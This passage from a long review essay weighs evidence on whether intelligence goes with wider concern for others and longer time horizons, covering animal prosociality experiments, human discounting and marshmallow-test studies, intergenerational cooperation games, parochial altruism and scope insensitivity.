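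The children's scores were within one standard deviation of the line fitted to the other primates. Humans are the species that makes Levin's claim seem plausible, because they have both wide concern and high intelligence. But if Burkart and colleagues are right, people may help so readily because their ancestors shared childcare, not because they are intelligent.

Burkart and colleagues also suggest that the motive to help came first and contributed to human intelligence. Combined with the abilities that apes already had, it could have led our ancestors to share goals, and later to develop language and teaching. That order resembles the causal version of Levin's claim. But marmosets acquired the same motive and remained far less intelligent than apes, so on this account wider concern raises intelligence only in a lineage that already has considerable ability. Comparisons between species also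 can't do much to test a sequence that happened once.

The sample is weaker than the number of species suggests. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out that all the sample's cooperative breeders apart from humans belong to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. Something else about that family could explain their scores. For eleven of the species, including chimpanzees, the sample contained only one group. In 2021 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees a button that ran a juice fountain for other chimpanzees, and found that some groups helped much more than others. The 12% may therefore not be typical of chimpanzees.

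Helpfulness also varies among marmosets. *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance and proactive prosociality* (Burkart, 2015) analysed 49 marmosets from 11 families. Groups with more adult female helpers delivered less food, while male helpers with more experience of rearing young delivered more. A female helper may soon try to breed, and the dominant female often responds with aggression that ends in abortion or infanticide, so female helpers have less to gain than males from staying and helping. Burkart cannot tell whether caring for young or these breeding strategies explain the variation, but large differences in intelligence are an unlikely explanation within one species.

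The infanticide also shows that a high score on the group service test does not necessarily mean a wide scope of concern. The test measures only how often animals feed members of their own group, who in marmosets are mostly relatives.

### Do marmosets mean to help?

Burkart and van Schaik (2020), in *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, looked for signs that marmosets deliver food with the goal of feeding a companion in mind, rather than out of a fixed habit. Pulling a handle delivered food to a separate compartment of the cage. The marmosets pulled it in 56% of trials when half the group was in that compartment, compared with 16% when it was empty. The empty condition came first, so loss of interest cannot explain the difference. The mere presence of companions cannot easily explain it either, because twice as many animals were near the handle when the other compartment was empty. However,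 the result comes from only one group, with 25 trials in each condition.

In another group, 79% of 231 successful pulls ended in the same second that a companion took the food. A marmoset that meant to feed its companion would behave this way, but so would one that held on while it could see food and let go when the food disappeared. When a partner left its food untouched, marmosets also tended to look at the partner or look around for it, as if they had expected it to eat. This tendency was weak overall (p = 0.061), but stronger when the donor had been more generous to that partner.

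Together, these results make it likely that marmosets represent the goal of getting food to a companion, though that goal is only seconds away. Marmosets are also not especially patient, so nothing suggests that their readiness to help comes with a long time horizon.

### Apes that help when asked

Chimpanzees help one another more than their scores in food tests suggest. In experiments by Shinya Yamamoto and colleagues, they handed a companion a tool it needed, though usually only after the companion reached for one. Researchers call this reactive prosociality, as opposed to proactive prosociality, which needs no request.

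Intelligence may still play a role, because an animal that helps with a particular problem has to work out what its companion is trying to do. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm*, suggest that this is why such sustained help seems limited to animals such as great apes, dolphins and elephants. Intelligence may therefore let an animal help in more ways without making it more willing to help.

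Verspeek and colleagues gave both food tests to 13 bonobos at a Belgian zoo. Seven passed a check that they understood the prosocial choice task. These seven chose the generous option in 53% of trials when a companion could get the food and in 49% when a panel blocked it, which was no real difference. In the group service test, the bonobos delivered food in only 8 of 350 trials, and three youngsters aged five to seven made all eight deliveries.

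The bonobos' failure fits the cooperative breeding hypothesis, since bonobo mothers raise their young with little help. It doesn't fit the self-domestication hypothesis, which holds that selection against aggression also made animals more generous. Bonobos are supposed to be a prime example of that process. But the experiment tested only one group, and two females had monopolised the apparatus whenever they could get food for themselves, which may have discouraged the others. Earlier experiments in which bonobos helped had tested mostly young animals.

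Verspeek and colleagues also mention negative results for two cooperative breeders, meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, and positive results for long-tailed macaques, which do not breed cooperatively. These studies used various methods, so they do not directly contradict the larger comparison, but shared care evidently does not guarantee success in every test.

### Crows, ravens and parrots

Birds offer a better chance to test the hypothesis, because about 15% to 25% of bird species breed cooperatively, compared with 2.5% to 3% of mammals, according to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) adapted the group service test for the crow family in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*. They tested 72 birds from eight species, in 11 groups. A bird that lands on a perch tips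 a seesaw and brings food within reach of the others, but can't reach it itself.

The two cooperative breeders delivered food in most trials. Two groups of azure-winged magpies did so in 98% and 64% of trials, and a group of carrion crows in 57%. Jackdaws, which nest in colonies but don't breed cooperatively, delivered food in 33% of trials, ravens in 21%, large-billed crows in 16% and rooks in 2%. Two groups of Siberian jays never did. One group of New Caledonian crows delivered food in 70% of trials, with a juvenile making nearly all the deliveries. Another group, which had only two birds, made none.

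Cooperative breeding predicted how often females landed on the perch but not how often males did. Among males, those from colonial species landed more often than those from species that defend territories. Horn and colleagues reran each analysis eight times, leaving out a different species each time, and the result for males held up every time but the result for females only twice. The result for females is also surprising because most helpers at the nest in wild azure-winged magpies and carrion crows are male. The sample included only two cooperative breeders, so the study supports the hypothesis only modestly. Horn and colleagues also say they have no reason to think the less helpful species are less intelligent.

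Ravens do very well on other tests, but they rarely helped a partner in the experiment reported in *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* (Massen, Lambert and colleagues, 2015). Eight young ravens received bottle tops as tokens, which a partner in the next compartment could trade for food. They gave the partner only 16 of 320 tokens. They also pushed 13 through the wire when no partner was there, so even the 16 may not have been meant to help. When they could trade the tokens themselves, they exchanged 318 of 320. Other ravens have saved tokens overnight to trade for their own reward, so a long time horizon, by the standards of animal experiments, need not come with a wide scope of concern.

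By contrast, seven of eight African grey parrots in a 2020 study by Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern passed tokens to a partner that could exchange them, starting on the first trial. They passed fewer when the partner could not exchange them. Blue-headed macaws hardly helped in the same test. Shared care of young does not explain the greys' helping, because they do not breed cooperatively. Their scores on the Primate Cognition Test Battery do not explain it either, because they were far below the ravens'.

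### Fish, rats and goats

Male convict cichlids, fish less than ten centimetres long, guard a nest and raise their young with a mate. Satoh, Bshary and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and antisocial choices in a monogamous cichlid with biparental care*, let males feed in either of two compartments. Both gave the male the same food, but choosing one also dropped food into a neighbouring tank. Males chose at random for the first two days. From the third day, they favoured the compartment that fed their mate when she was in the neighbouring tank, but kept choosing at random when that tank was empty.

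The males' choices also depended on the recipient and on whether their mate was watching. They fed an unfamiliar female when their mate was absent, but withheld food from her when their mate was in view. They also withheld food from rival males. A general attraction to food or company can't explain this pattern, but the males may have learned by practice which compartment led to a sight they liked, without thinking about their mate's needs. The experiment shows only a preference, because the males gave up no food either way. Even so, such behavior in a fish is hard to reconcile with the idea that selective helping requires a large brain.

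In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason placed rats in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube. Of 30 rats, 23 learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 controls that had an empty tube or one holding a toy rat. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued from their own experiments in 2014 that rats may open the door to gain company rather than to relieve distress. Helping may not require empathy at all, since *Cataglyphis cursor* ants dig out a trapped nestmate and bite at the thread holding it. They don't do this for ants from other colonies.

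A later study by Bartal's team tested which rats other rats would help. Rats freed strangers of their own strain, but freed strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed its members but not members of their own. Their scope of concern depended on which rats they had lived with, and could widen or shift without any change in their intelligence.

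The apparatus in one experiment made goats look generous when they may have been seeking food for themselves. For *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?*, Pahl, Rault and colleagues (2025) built a pivoting arm that lowered a food dispenser for other goats when one goat stood on a platform. Ten of 12 dwarf goats learned to use it without training, and they used it more when the dispenser held food. But after 66% of 1,581 uses, the goat on the platform headed for the food within five seconds. In 12.9% of cases, a goat got some.

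Pahl and colleagues classed the remaining uses as prosocial and found that they lasted longer, which would give a companion time to eat. However, a goat may stay on a platform because it likes climbing, and the control sessions lacked the light and noise that accompanied food. The goats were also more likely to go for the food in the second test session than in the first. Pahl and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the possible motives, and goats trying to feed themselves would explain the results at least as easily.

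### Strangers and neighbouring groups

Most of these experiments involved mates or members of the same group. To find out how far concern extends, researchers also have to study how animals treat outsiders. Chimpanzees and bonobos are useful to compare because they are closely related and have brains of similar size.

Jingzhi Tan and Brian Hare tested bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo for *Bonobos Share with Strangers* (2013). A bonobo with a pile of food could open a door to let in another bonobo, and bonobos gave up some of their food to be with a stranger. They also helped a stranger reach food when the two could not meet, but they gave up their own food only if they could interact with the stranger. Their generosity therefore seems to come partly from an interest in meeting new bonobos. That may be why adults at the Belgian zoo, who knew all their companions,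 did so little for them.

Wild bonobos also cooperate with outsiders. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck followed two neighbouring groups in the Kokolopori reserve for two years, and reported in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023) that members of the two groups groomed one another, shared food and formed alliances. Individuals that cooperated more within their own group also cooperated more with outsiders, and they favoured outsiders who were cooperative themselves. Kinship and immediate reciprocation did not explain the pattern. The study covered only two groups, so it is hard to know how typical such close relations are.

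Chimpanzees are usually hostile to neighbouring communities. Males patrol the edges of their territory and sometimes kill outsiders, typically when they greatly outnumber the victim. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues combined decades of records from 18 chimpanzee and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees and one suspected killing by bonobos. At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees expanded their territory by about 22% after a series of such killings. The raids require males to take risks together, so animals that cooperate within their group can also be violent towards outsiders.

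A difference in intelligence probably does not explain the contrast. Researchers more often point to bonobos' richer food supplies and alliances between females, which make it less worthwhile for males to attack neighbours. But Maud Mouginot and colleagues reported in 2024 that male bonobos act aggressively towards other males more often than male chimpanzees do. A species' behaviour within its group is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat outsiders.

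### Humpbacks and killer whales

Some dramatic reports of concern for other species involve humpback whales. In 2017 Robert Pitman and colleagues collected 115 accounts of encounters between humpbacks and killer whales. Humpbacks often approached killer whales that were attacking or feeding, then slapped them with their flippers and tails or charged at them. When humpbacks met killer whales during an attack, the prey was another humpback in only 11% of cases. In the other cases the prey belonged to other species, including seals, sea lions, other whales and a fish, and some of these animals escaped.

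Many of these observations came from people who happened to be nearby, and observers may be more likely to report a rescue than an encounter in which nothing happened. Pitman and colleagues suggest that humpbacks respond to the calls of attacking killer whales before they know what the prey is. Killer whales hunt humpback calves, so approaching these calls could protect calves, including relatives, often enough for natural selection to favour the habit. Helping a seal would then be a side effect. Driving killer whales away might also make the area safer for the humpbacks' own young.

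Pitman and colleagues could not rule out altruism towards other species, partly because some humpbacks kept interfering when the killer whales' prey was clearly not a humpback. But a whale that has begun to drive off a predator may continue regardless of what the predator is hunting. It would be better evidence of concern for the victim if humpbacks stayed to protect a seal after the killer whales had stopped calling, but left when there was no prey.

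## How far ahead do people look, and do the more intelligent look further?

People plan much further ahead than any other animal, at least if we count only goals that the animal has in mind. The longest wait in the tool-saving experiments was 17 hours, by a raven, whereas a person may save for a retirement 40 years away. Humans are also the only species known to pursue outcomes they never expect to see, such as when they plant trees that will mature after their death. Harvester ants store food that outlasts them, but nothing suggests that they know this.

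Humans are also the best problem-solvers, which makes them the strongest case for Levin's claim. People vary widely in patience, so comparing them with one another is a way to test the claim.

### From preschool to old age

The ability to wait for a better reward changes dramatically in the preschool years and keeps maturing into early adolescence, according to *Waiting for the better reward*. In one experiment in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, three-year-olds waited an average of 457 seconds for a second marshmallow and four-year-olds waited 644, out of a possible 900. Some tests can miss the changes after preschool. *Neuropsychological Development of Cool and Hot Executive Functions*, a review, describes two studies in which seven-year-olds already did about as well as the test allowed. A third study, which used choices between sooner and later rewards,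 found improvement between the ages of 6 and 12.

Children look further ahead as they get better at solving problems, but over the same years they also gain language, experience and reasons to trust adults, so this pattern does not show that intelligence lengthens their time horizons.

Patience also changes during adulthood. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports results from the Global Preference Survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. Middle-aged people were the most patient in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, while patience declined steadily with age in the other countries. Because the pattern differs between the two groups of countries, brain ageing alone probably doesn't explain it.

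### Language, calendars and pensions

An adult's time horizon depends partly on things outside the brain. Language lets people prepare for a drought or an old age they have never experienced, because others have described it to them. A calendar can remind them of a distant date at the right time. A pension scheme can take money from a worker's pay every month whether or not the worker thinks about retirement. Like a ground squirrel fattening for winter, the worker can prepare without thinking ahead, but people designed the pension with old age in mind and can change it if they start to live longer.

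Some researchers think grammar affects patience too. Falk and colleagues found more patience in countries whose main language lets people talk about the future in the present tense, as in "it rains tomorrow" (r = 0.32). They found the same link among people interviewed in different languages within one country. But a country's average patience was even more closely related to its individualism (r = 0.65) and its share of Protestants (r = 0.45). Languages spread along with religions and customs, so this is weak evidence that grammar itself makes people patient.

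### A preference that reverses

People who make long-term plans often abandon them when a temptation is close, much as apes choose more patiently when both rewards are delayed. The formula for the macaques' juice choices, value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay), predicts the same reversal with money. If k is 0.6 per year, someone offered $500 in one year or $750 in two prefers to wait for the $750, but a year later, when the $500 is available immediately, they prefer the $500.

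Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, because a graph of value against delay is a hyperbola. If value fell by the same percentage every year, adding a year to both delays would reduce the value of both payments in the same proportion, and the preference would never reverse.

### Patience in 61 countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, gave choices like these to 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans first chose between $500 immediately and $550 in a year, and people elsewhere chose between similar amounts relative to local incomes. Those who took the money immediately were then offered $600 in a year, and if they still refused to wait, $750. The researchers combined all the answers into a score from 0, for people who always favoured the future, to 19, for people who never did.

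The average score was 10.3, and country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation, so most of it was among people within the same country.

Just over half of the participants (54%) showed at least one of the inconsistencies the researchers looked for. The most common was discounting gains more than losses, which 40% of participants did. Someone might prefer receiving $500 now to receiving $550 in a year, but also prefer paying $500 now to paying $550 in a year. No single value of k can produce both choices, so the hyperbolic formula is only a rough description of how people treat the future.

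People were less patient in poorer and more unequal countries, especially those with extreme inflation. This may show good foresight. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 at the end of the year will buy only what $367 buys now, so anyone who sees this coming is better off taking $500 now.

People with more savings and other assets were also generally more patient, except for the very richest. But having a high or low income for one's country did not predict the score. The payments were hypothetical, and participants tended to be younger and better educated than the general population, so the ranking of countries is only approximate.

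### Do more intelligent people wait longer?

The most direct evidence comes from *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008), which combined the results of 24 studies. More intelligent people tended to discount later rewards less, with an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting. The type of intelligence test made no difference, and there was no sign that researchers had left contrary results unpublished.

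A correlation of this size means intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in patience. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average intelligence are also more patient than average, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

The cause of the link is uncertain, as Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge in *Individual differences in delay discounting*. More intelligent people tend to earn more, and someone who can already pay the rent can wait more easily. They may also be quicker to notice that an extra $50 on $500 is a better return than most banks offer, which takes arithmetic rather than concern for the future. Most of these choices involve money a few months or a year away. They measure how much people value a later reward, and someone who values it little may still be able to plan decades ahead.

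The Global Preference Survey covers many more people, but its measure of cognitive ability is crude. Falk and colleagues asked people to rate their own maths ability on an 11-point scale. Each extra point went with 0.028 standard deviations more patience, so people with the top rating were about 0.28 standard deviations more patient than those with the lowest. The link was positive in almost every country. Falk and colleagues also told people to assume there would be no inflation, which should have removed one possible confounder. The measure of patience seems to reflect real behaviour, since people one standard deviation more patient were about 15% more likely to have saved money in the previous year.

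The survey also measured altruism by asking how willing people were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate. Altruism increased by 0.044 standard deviations per point of self-rated maths skill, a steeper rise than for patience. Taken at face value, these results suggest that more intelligent people have longer time horizons and a wider scope of concern.

However, people who rated their maths highly also reported more trust, more willingness to take risks and more desire to punish unfair treatment of others or take revenge. Some people may simply choose high numbers whenever they rate themselves. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since the link with maths was weakest for patience, where a self-rating made up only 29% of the measure, and strongest for trust, which the survey measured with a single self-rating.

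Across the 76 countries, average patience and average altruism were almost completely uncorrelated (−0.01). Within a country, more patient people could still be more altruistic, but if a single quantity underlay both time horizon and scope of concern, one might expect at least a weak correlation between the averages.

### The marshmallow test

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues began leaving preschool children at Stanford University alone with a treat. A child who waited for the adult to come back got a larger treat, and a child who couldn't wait could ring a bell and have the smaller one. Children who waited longer later scored higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Many people concluded that patience at age four determines how a person's life turns out.

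Many of the children Mischel tested had parents who worked at Stanford. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) therefore examined a larger and more varied group of American children (910, according to Education Week, 2018), who had taken a seven-minute version of the test at age four and a half. Each extra minute of waiting predicted maths and reading achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15, roughly half the size of the original effect. When Watts and colleagues took account of the children's families, homes and early abilities, the link shrank by about two-thirds.

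Among children whose mothers had a college degree, 68% waited the full seven minutes, compared with 45% of the others. The study shows that patience at four adds little to the prediction of later achievement once a child's early ability and home are taken into account. Intelligence and patience may still be related. If bright children both wait longer and learn faster, accounting for early ability should weaken the link between waiting and later achievement.

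How long a child waits also predicts little about adult life. *Delay of gratification and adult outcomes* (Sperber, Vandell and colleagues, 2024) followed up 702 of the same children at age 26. Those who had waited longer had slightly more education (r = 0.17), but almost none of the links with adult outcomes were statistically significant after similar adjustments. Sperber and colleagues also note that most of the link with achievement in the 2018 study came from children who gave up very early. The test may therefore detect poor impulse control better than it measures foresight.

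Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification*, traced 113 of Mischel's original children, by then in their forties. Waiting time in preschool had an average correlation of only 0.02 with 11 outcomes such as wealth, savings and education. An index that added ratings of self-control at ages 17, 27 and 37 had an average correlation of 0.19. Later self-control seems to predict these outcomes better than a few minutes of waiting at age four, although the sample was small and unusually well off.

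A child also has little reason to wait for a treat that may never come. In *Varieties of trust*, preschoolers waited an average of 734 seconds under ordinary conditions, but two groups that had first experienced failed commitments averaged 535 and 394 seconds. The children in those two groups were presumably no less intelligent. If children from poorer homes have seen more promises broken, trust could also explain part of the difference between families.

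### Leaving something for the next group

Concern for future generations combines a long time horizon with a wide scope of concern. It is difficult to sustain because, as *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* points out, future people can neither take part in today's decisions nor hold anyone to account for them. They also cannot repay the people who help them, whereas a vampire bat that shares a blood meal may be fed in return.

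In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) turned this problem into a game. Groups of five Americans recruited online shared a pool of 100 units worth real money, and each player could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. Players gained nothing by taking less, since only later groups could benefit.

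When the players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second group were still full when that group arrived, and none lasted to the fourth group. Hauser and colleagues then tried 20 new pools in which the players voted. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted until the game ended.

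Some simple arithmetic shows how much of this success came from the rule itself. Suppose that each player is restrained with probability 0.68, independently of the others, and that restrained players take 10 units while the rest take 20. Without a vote, the pool refills only if all five are restrained:

0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15

With a vote, three restrained players are enough to set the median at 10, and the chance of having at least three is about 0.81. The same people would therefore save the pool more than five times as often, without being any more patient or intelligent. Voting also made people more willing to hold back, perhaps because they no longer feared that someone else would waste their sacrifice. The share of restrained players rose to 88%, which raises the chance of success to about 0.99.

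The vote had to bind everyone to work. In another version, three players were bound by a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. In simulations of long games based on the players' actual choices, 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one.

Hauser and colleagues assigned players to the different rules at random and included only those who had passed the same comprehension tests, so differences in intelligence are very unlikely to explain the results. The results are therefore good evidence that institutions can lengthen a group's time horizon without making its members more intelligent. But the vote worked only because most players already cared about later groups, since five selfish players would have voted to take everything. Inventing voting may also require human intelligence, even if benefiting from it does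 not. And the players were giving up less than a dollar, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up cheap fuel for people in the next century.

A group can also look further ahead if one member is assigned to represent future generations. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which groups of three had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one. Of the groups with such a representative, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of ordinary groups.

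Concern for the future can still be selective. In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, researchers divided people into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Participants could take 3,600 points and leave a future participant with a worse choice of payoffs, or take 2,700 and avoid doing so. Their willingness to take less depended on which group the future participant belonged to, even though the groups were based only on taste in paintings.

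## How wide is human concern for others?

People send money to victims of distant disasters, and a few give a kidney to someone they have never met. No other species is known to act for such distant others. But people tend to put their own group first, and can favour a stranger just because they both prefer Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's. What people give also often depends little on how many individuals it will help.

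### Favouring one's own group

Parochial altruism means making sacrifices for one's own group while being indifferent or hostile to outsiders. Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr tested for it in Papua New Guinea with people from different language groups (*Parochial altruism in humans*, 2006). One player could share money with a second, and a third could then pay to fine the first for being selfish. Each unit the third player spent took three from the first.

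Players gave more to members of their own language group. Third players also punished selfishness much more when the victim belonged to their group, whichever group the selfish player came from. They seemed to be protecting their own group rather than simply attacking outsiders. First players expected leniency from third players in their own group, and they behaved selfishly more often when the third player came from that group.

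*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many other experiments and found the same bias. People cooperated more with members of their own group, though the average effect was only small to medium. The bias came from favouring insiders, not from a wish to harm outsiders.

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) tested 18,411 people for favouritism towards their own nation. Each participant made 12 decisions, each with a different partner. The participant started with 10 units, each representing two and a half minutes of average pay in their country, and could give any number to the partner, who would receive double. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or someone whose nationality the participant did not know.

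In all 42 nations, people gave more to compatriots. The difference was statistically significant in 39 nations, but was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. People gave away an average of 41% of their units, although only a third of their partners were identified as compatriots. The units were imaginary for most participants, but real payments made no clear difference in the three nations where the researchers tested them. Participants also expected compatriots to give more, so part of the favouritism may reflect hope of a return rather than greater concern.

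When participants believed their choices would appear online, they gave more to everyone, but their favouritism stayed the same. Favouritism also did not depend on a nation's religiosity or quality of government. The standard deviations that Romano and colleagues report imply that only about 1% of the variation in favouritism was between nations rather than within them.

### Could war have made people altruistic?

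Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, proposed that altruism and hostility to outsiders evolved together because groups with both traits won wars. In their model, one gene makes a person altruistic or selfish, and another makes a person parochial or tolerant. Neither altruism nor parochialism pays within a group, as the model's standard values show:

- An altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 adults in the group share. The altruist gets back less than 0.001.
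- When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, or up to 0.026. A parochial person gains nothing.

These payoffs determine how many children people have, so without war both altruism and parochialism should disappear.

War changes the outcome in the model. Parochial people make meetings between groups more likely to turn hostile, but only those who are also altruistic will risk their lives in a fight. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If fighters make up 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the chance is 20%. A war kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group wins, it also kills a share of the losing group's survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference in fighter shares, or half in this example. Children of the winners then settle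 in the losers' territory.

Over thousands of simulated generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were fighters, and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds of people were fighters, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. A fighter would have had more children by being selfish or tolerant. But wars tended to set groups with many fighters against groups with few, so the benefits of victory went mostly to other fighters. As in Hamilton's rule, help went to others with the same genes, but because of war rather than close kinship.

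The model does not require an implausible amount of killing. In its warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of the rate in one estimate based on archaeology and studies of recent small-scale societies. The model also doesn't depend on intelligence. If it is right, the process that extended human helping beyond the family also made people hostile to outsiders.

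A simulation can show only that such a history was possible. Choi and Bowles say that there is no evidence for the two genes and that teaching and experience can easily redirect or override human parochialism. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) describes the evidence for the model's assumptions about early warfare as mixed. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars consider the genetic version implausible. A cultural version, in which people become more altruistic and more parochial during conflicts, may still be right.

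Laboratory results fit the genetic version poorly. It implies that people will help their group without expecting anything back and will attack outsiders who have done nothing to them. Yamagishi and Mifune (2016), in *Parochial altruism*, found no experimental support for unconditional help and mostly negative evidence on unprovoked attacks. There are exceptions, such as an experiment described by Rusch and colleagues in which people helped their own group at the expense of a defenceless one, even though they could have helped their own group without harming the other.

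### Are altruists more parochial?

Böhm and colleagues tested the cultural version by measuring altruism and parochialism separately. For altruism, people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group. For parochialism, they divided money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves.

Among German students, German football fans and American supporters of rival parties, more altruistic people were less parochial (correlations of about 0.5). Across all five of the team's studies, 43% of the results combined altruism with equal treatment of both groups, and 14% combined it with mild favouritism.

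Altruism can still contribute to conflict. The football fans could pay into a fund that helped their own side and hurt the rival club's fans, and both altruism and parochialism made them pay more. In a similar game, the party supporters could also pay into a fund that helped their own side without hurting the other. Altruism was about four times as strongly related to payments into this fund as to payments into the harmful one.

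The team also studied the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who often fight neighbouring peoples. Those living near the border had taken part in more recent violence than those living inland, and they were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom but no more parochial. Across both places, 100 of 111 people showed mild favouritism when the outsider came from a particular hostile group. By contrast, 236 Americans were slightly more parochial when the two groups were the pair they thought most in conflict, such as Republicans and Democrats, but they were no more altruistic.

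So conflict seems to affect concern for others, but it doesn't reliably increase altruism and parochialism together. Rusch and colleagues report that an outbreak of violence in Northern Ireland even reduced donations to people's own side. The American results also show that the same person can be parochial towards one group and fair to another. A person's scope of concern therefore has no single boundary that applies in every situation.

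### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

We might expect someone whose concern reaches many individuals to give more when more of them need help. Scope insensitivity means valuing a benefit almost the same however many individuals it reaches. The best-known example is from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues. They asked about 1,200 people in two Georgia shopping malls what they would pay for nets to keep migrating waterfowl out of oil ponds. Each person read that the nets would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

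| Birds saved | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

To explain this result, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that all three groups pictured a helpless bird drowning in oil and responded to how upsetting that image was. The image is much the same whether the number of birds is 2,000 or 200,000.

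The study has weaknesses, and Exxon, an interested party, paid for it after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, expecting the authorities to use a similar survey to estimate the damage. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so someone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen little difference. A few very large offers also distorted the averages. When Carson excluded the extreme answers, offers rose with the percentage saved.

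Carson lists more than 30 surveys in which people offered to pay significantly more for a larger benefit, such as preventing more road deaths. He blames small samples, confusing questions and hurried interviews for most of the surveys that failed to show this. People may also doubt that a very large programme will work. In one survey, respondents offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them.

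But people can notice a number without responding to it in proportion. In a smaller study with the bird questionnaire, 87 people thought aloud as they answered. Without the two largest offers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88, so a hundred times as many birds raised the average by only 64%. In another survey that Carson cites as evidence of sensitivity, people offered $29 to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57. Later results have also been mixed. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. In their main analysis, offers clearly differed only between the small spill and the very large one.

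It would be unreasonable to expect offers to rise in strict proportion to the number of birds, because someone who offered $80 to save 2,000 would have to offer $8,000 to save 200,000. Economists also expect each additional unit of most goods to be worth less than the one before. That reasoning is harder to apply to lives, since the last victim has as much to lose as the first. Yet the value people place on saving lives grows more and more slowly as the number of lives increases, a pattern called *psychophysical numbing*. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, a brain-imaging study from July 2026, reports weaker responses to larger numbers of lives at risk and to deaths in foreign countries.

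### Understanding a number and being moved by it

The bird surveys suggest that people can think about many others without being moved by how many there are. An adult who reads about 200,000 birds understands that this is far more than 2,000, which takes language and arithmetic that no other animal is known to have. But understanding the number is not enough for care in Levin's sense, which also requires being willing to spend energy.

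The scope of human concern is therefore enormous if measured by the most distant being for whom a person will give up anything, but much smaller if measured by how much more a person will give when more beings need help. A chart of only the outer boundary of concern would not show the second measure.

Intelligence might help people act on what they understand by letting them calculate. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025) reports that donors respond more consistently to numbers if they decide what they would give to one needy person before deciding what they would give to the whole group. The first decision gives them a figure to multiply, and it need not make them feel more for each person in the group.

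In the related identifiable-victim effect, people give more to one particular person than to a large anonymous group. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, perhaps because learning of the larger problem weakened their sympathy for Rokia.

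The evidence for this effect now looks much weaker. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 1,000 people online and found essentially no difference between one victim and many. A 2016 meta-analysis had already found an average effect of only r = 0.05. The weak response to numbers in the bird surveys does not depend on this effect, because none of those surveys described an individual bird. If people give the same amount to one named child as to millions of anonymous people, the number of people in need still makes little difference to how much they give.

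### Measuring the moral circle

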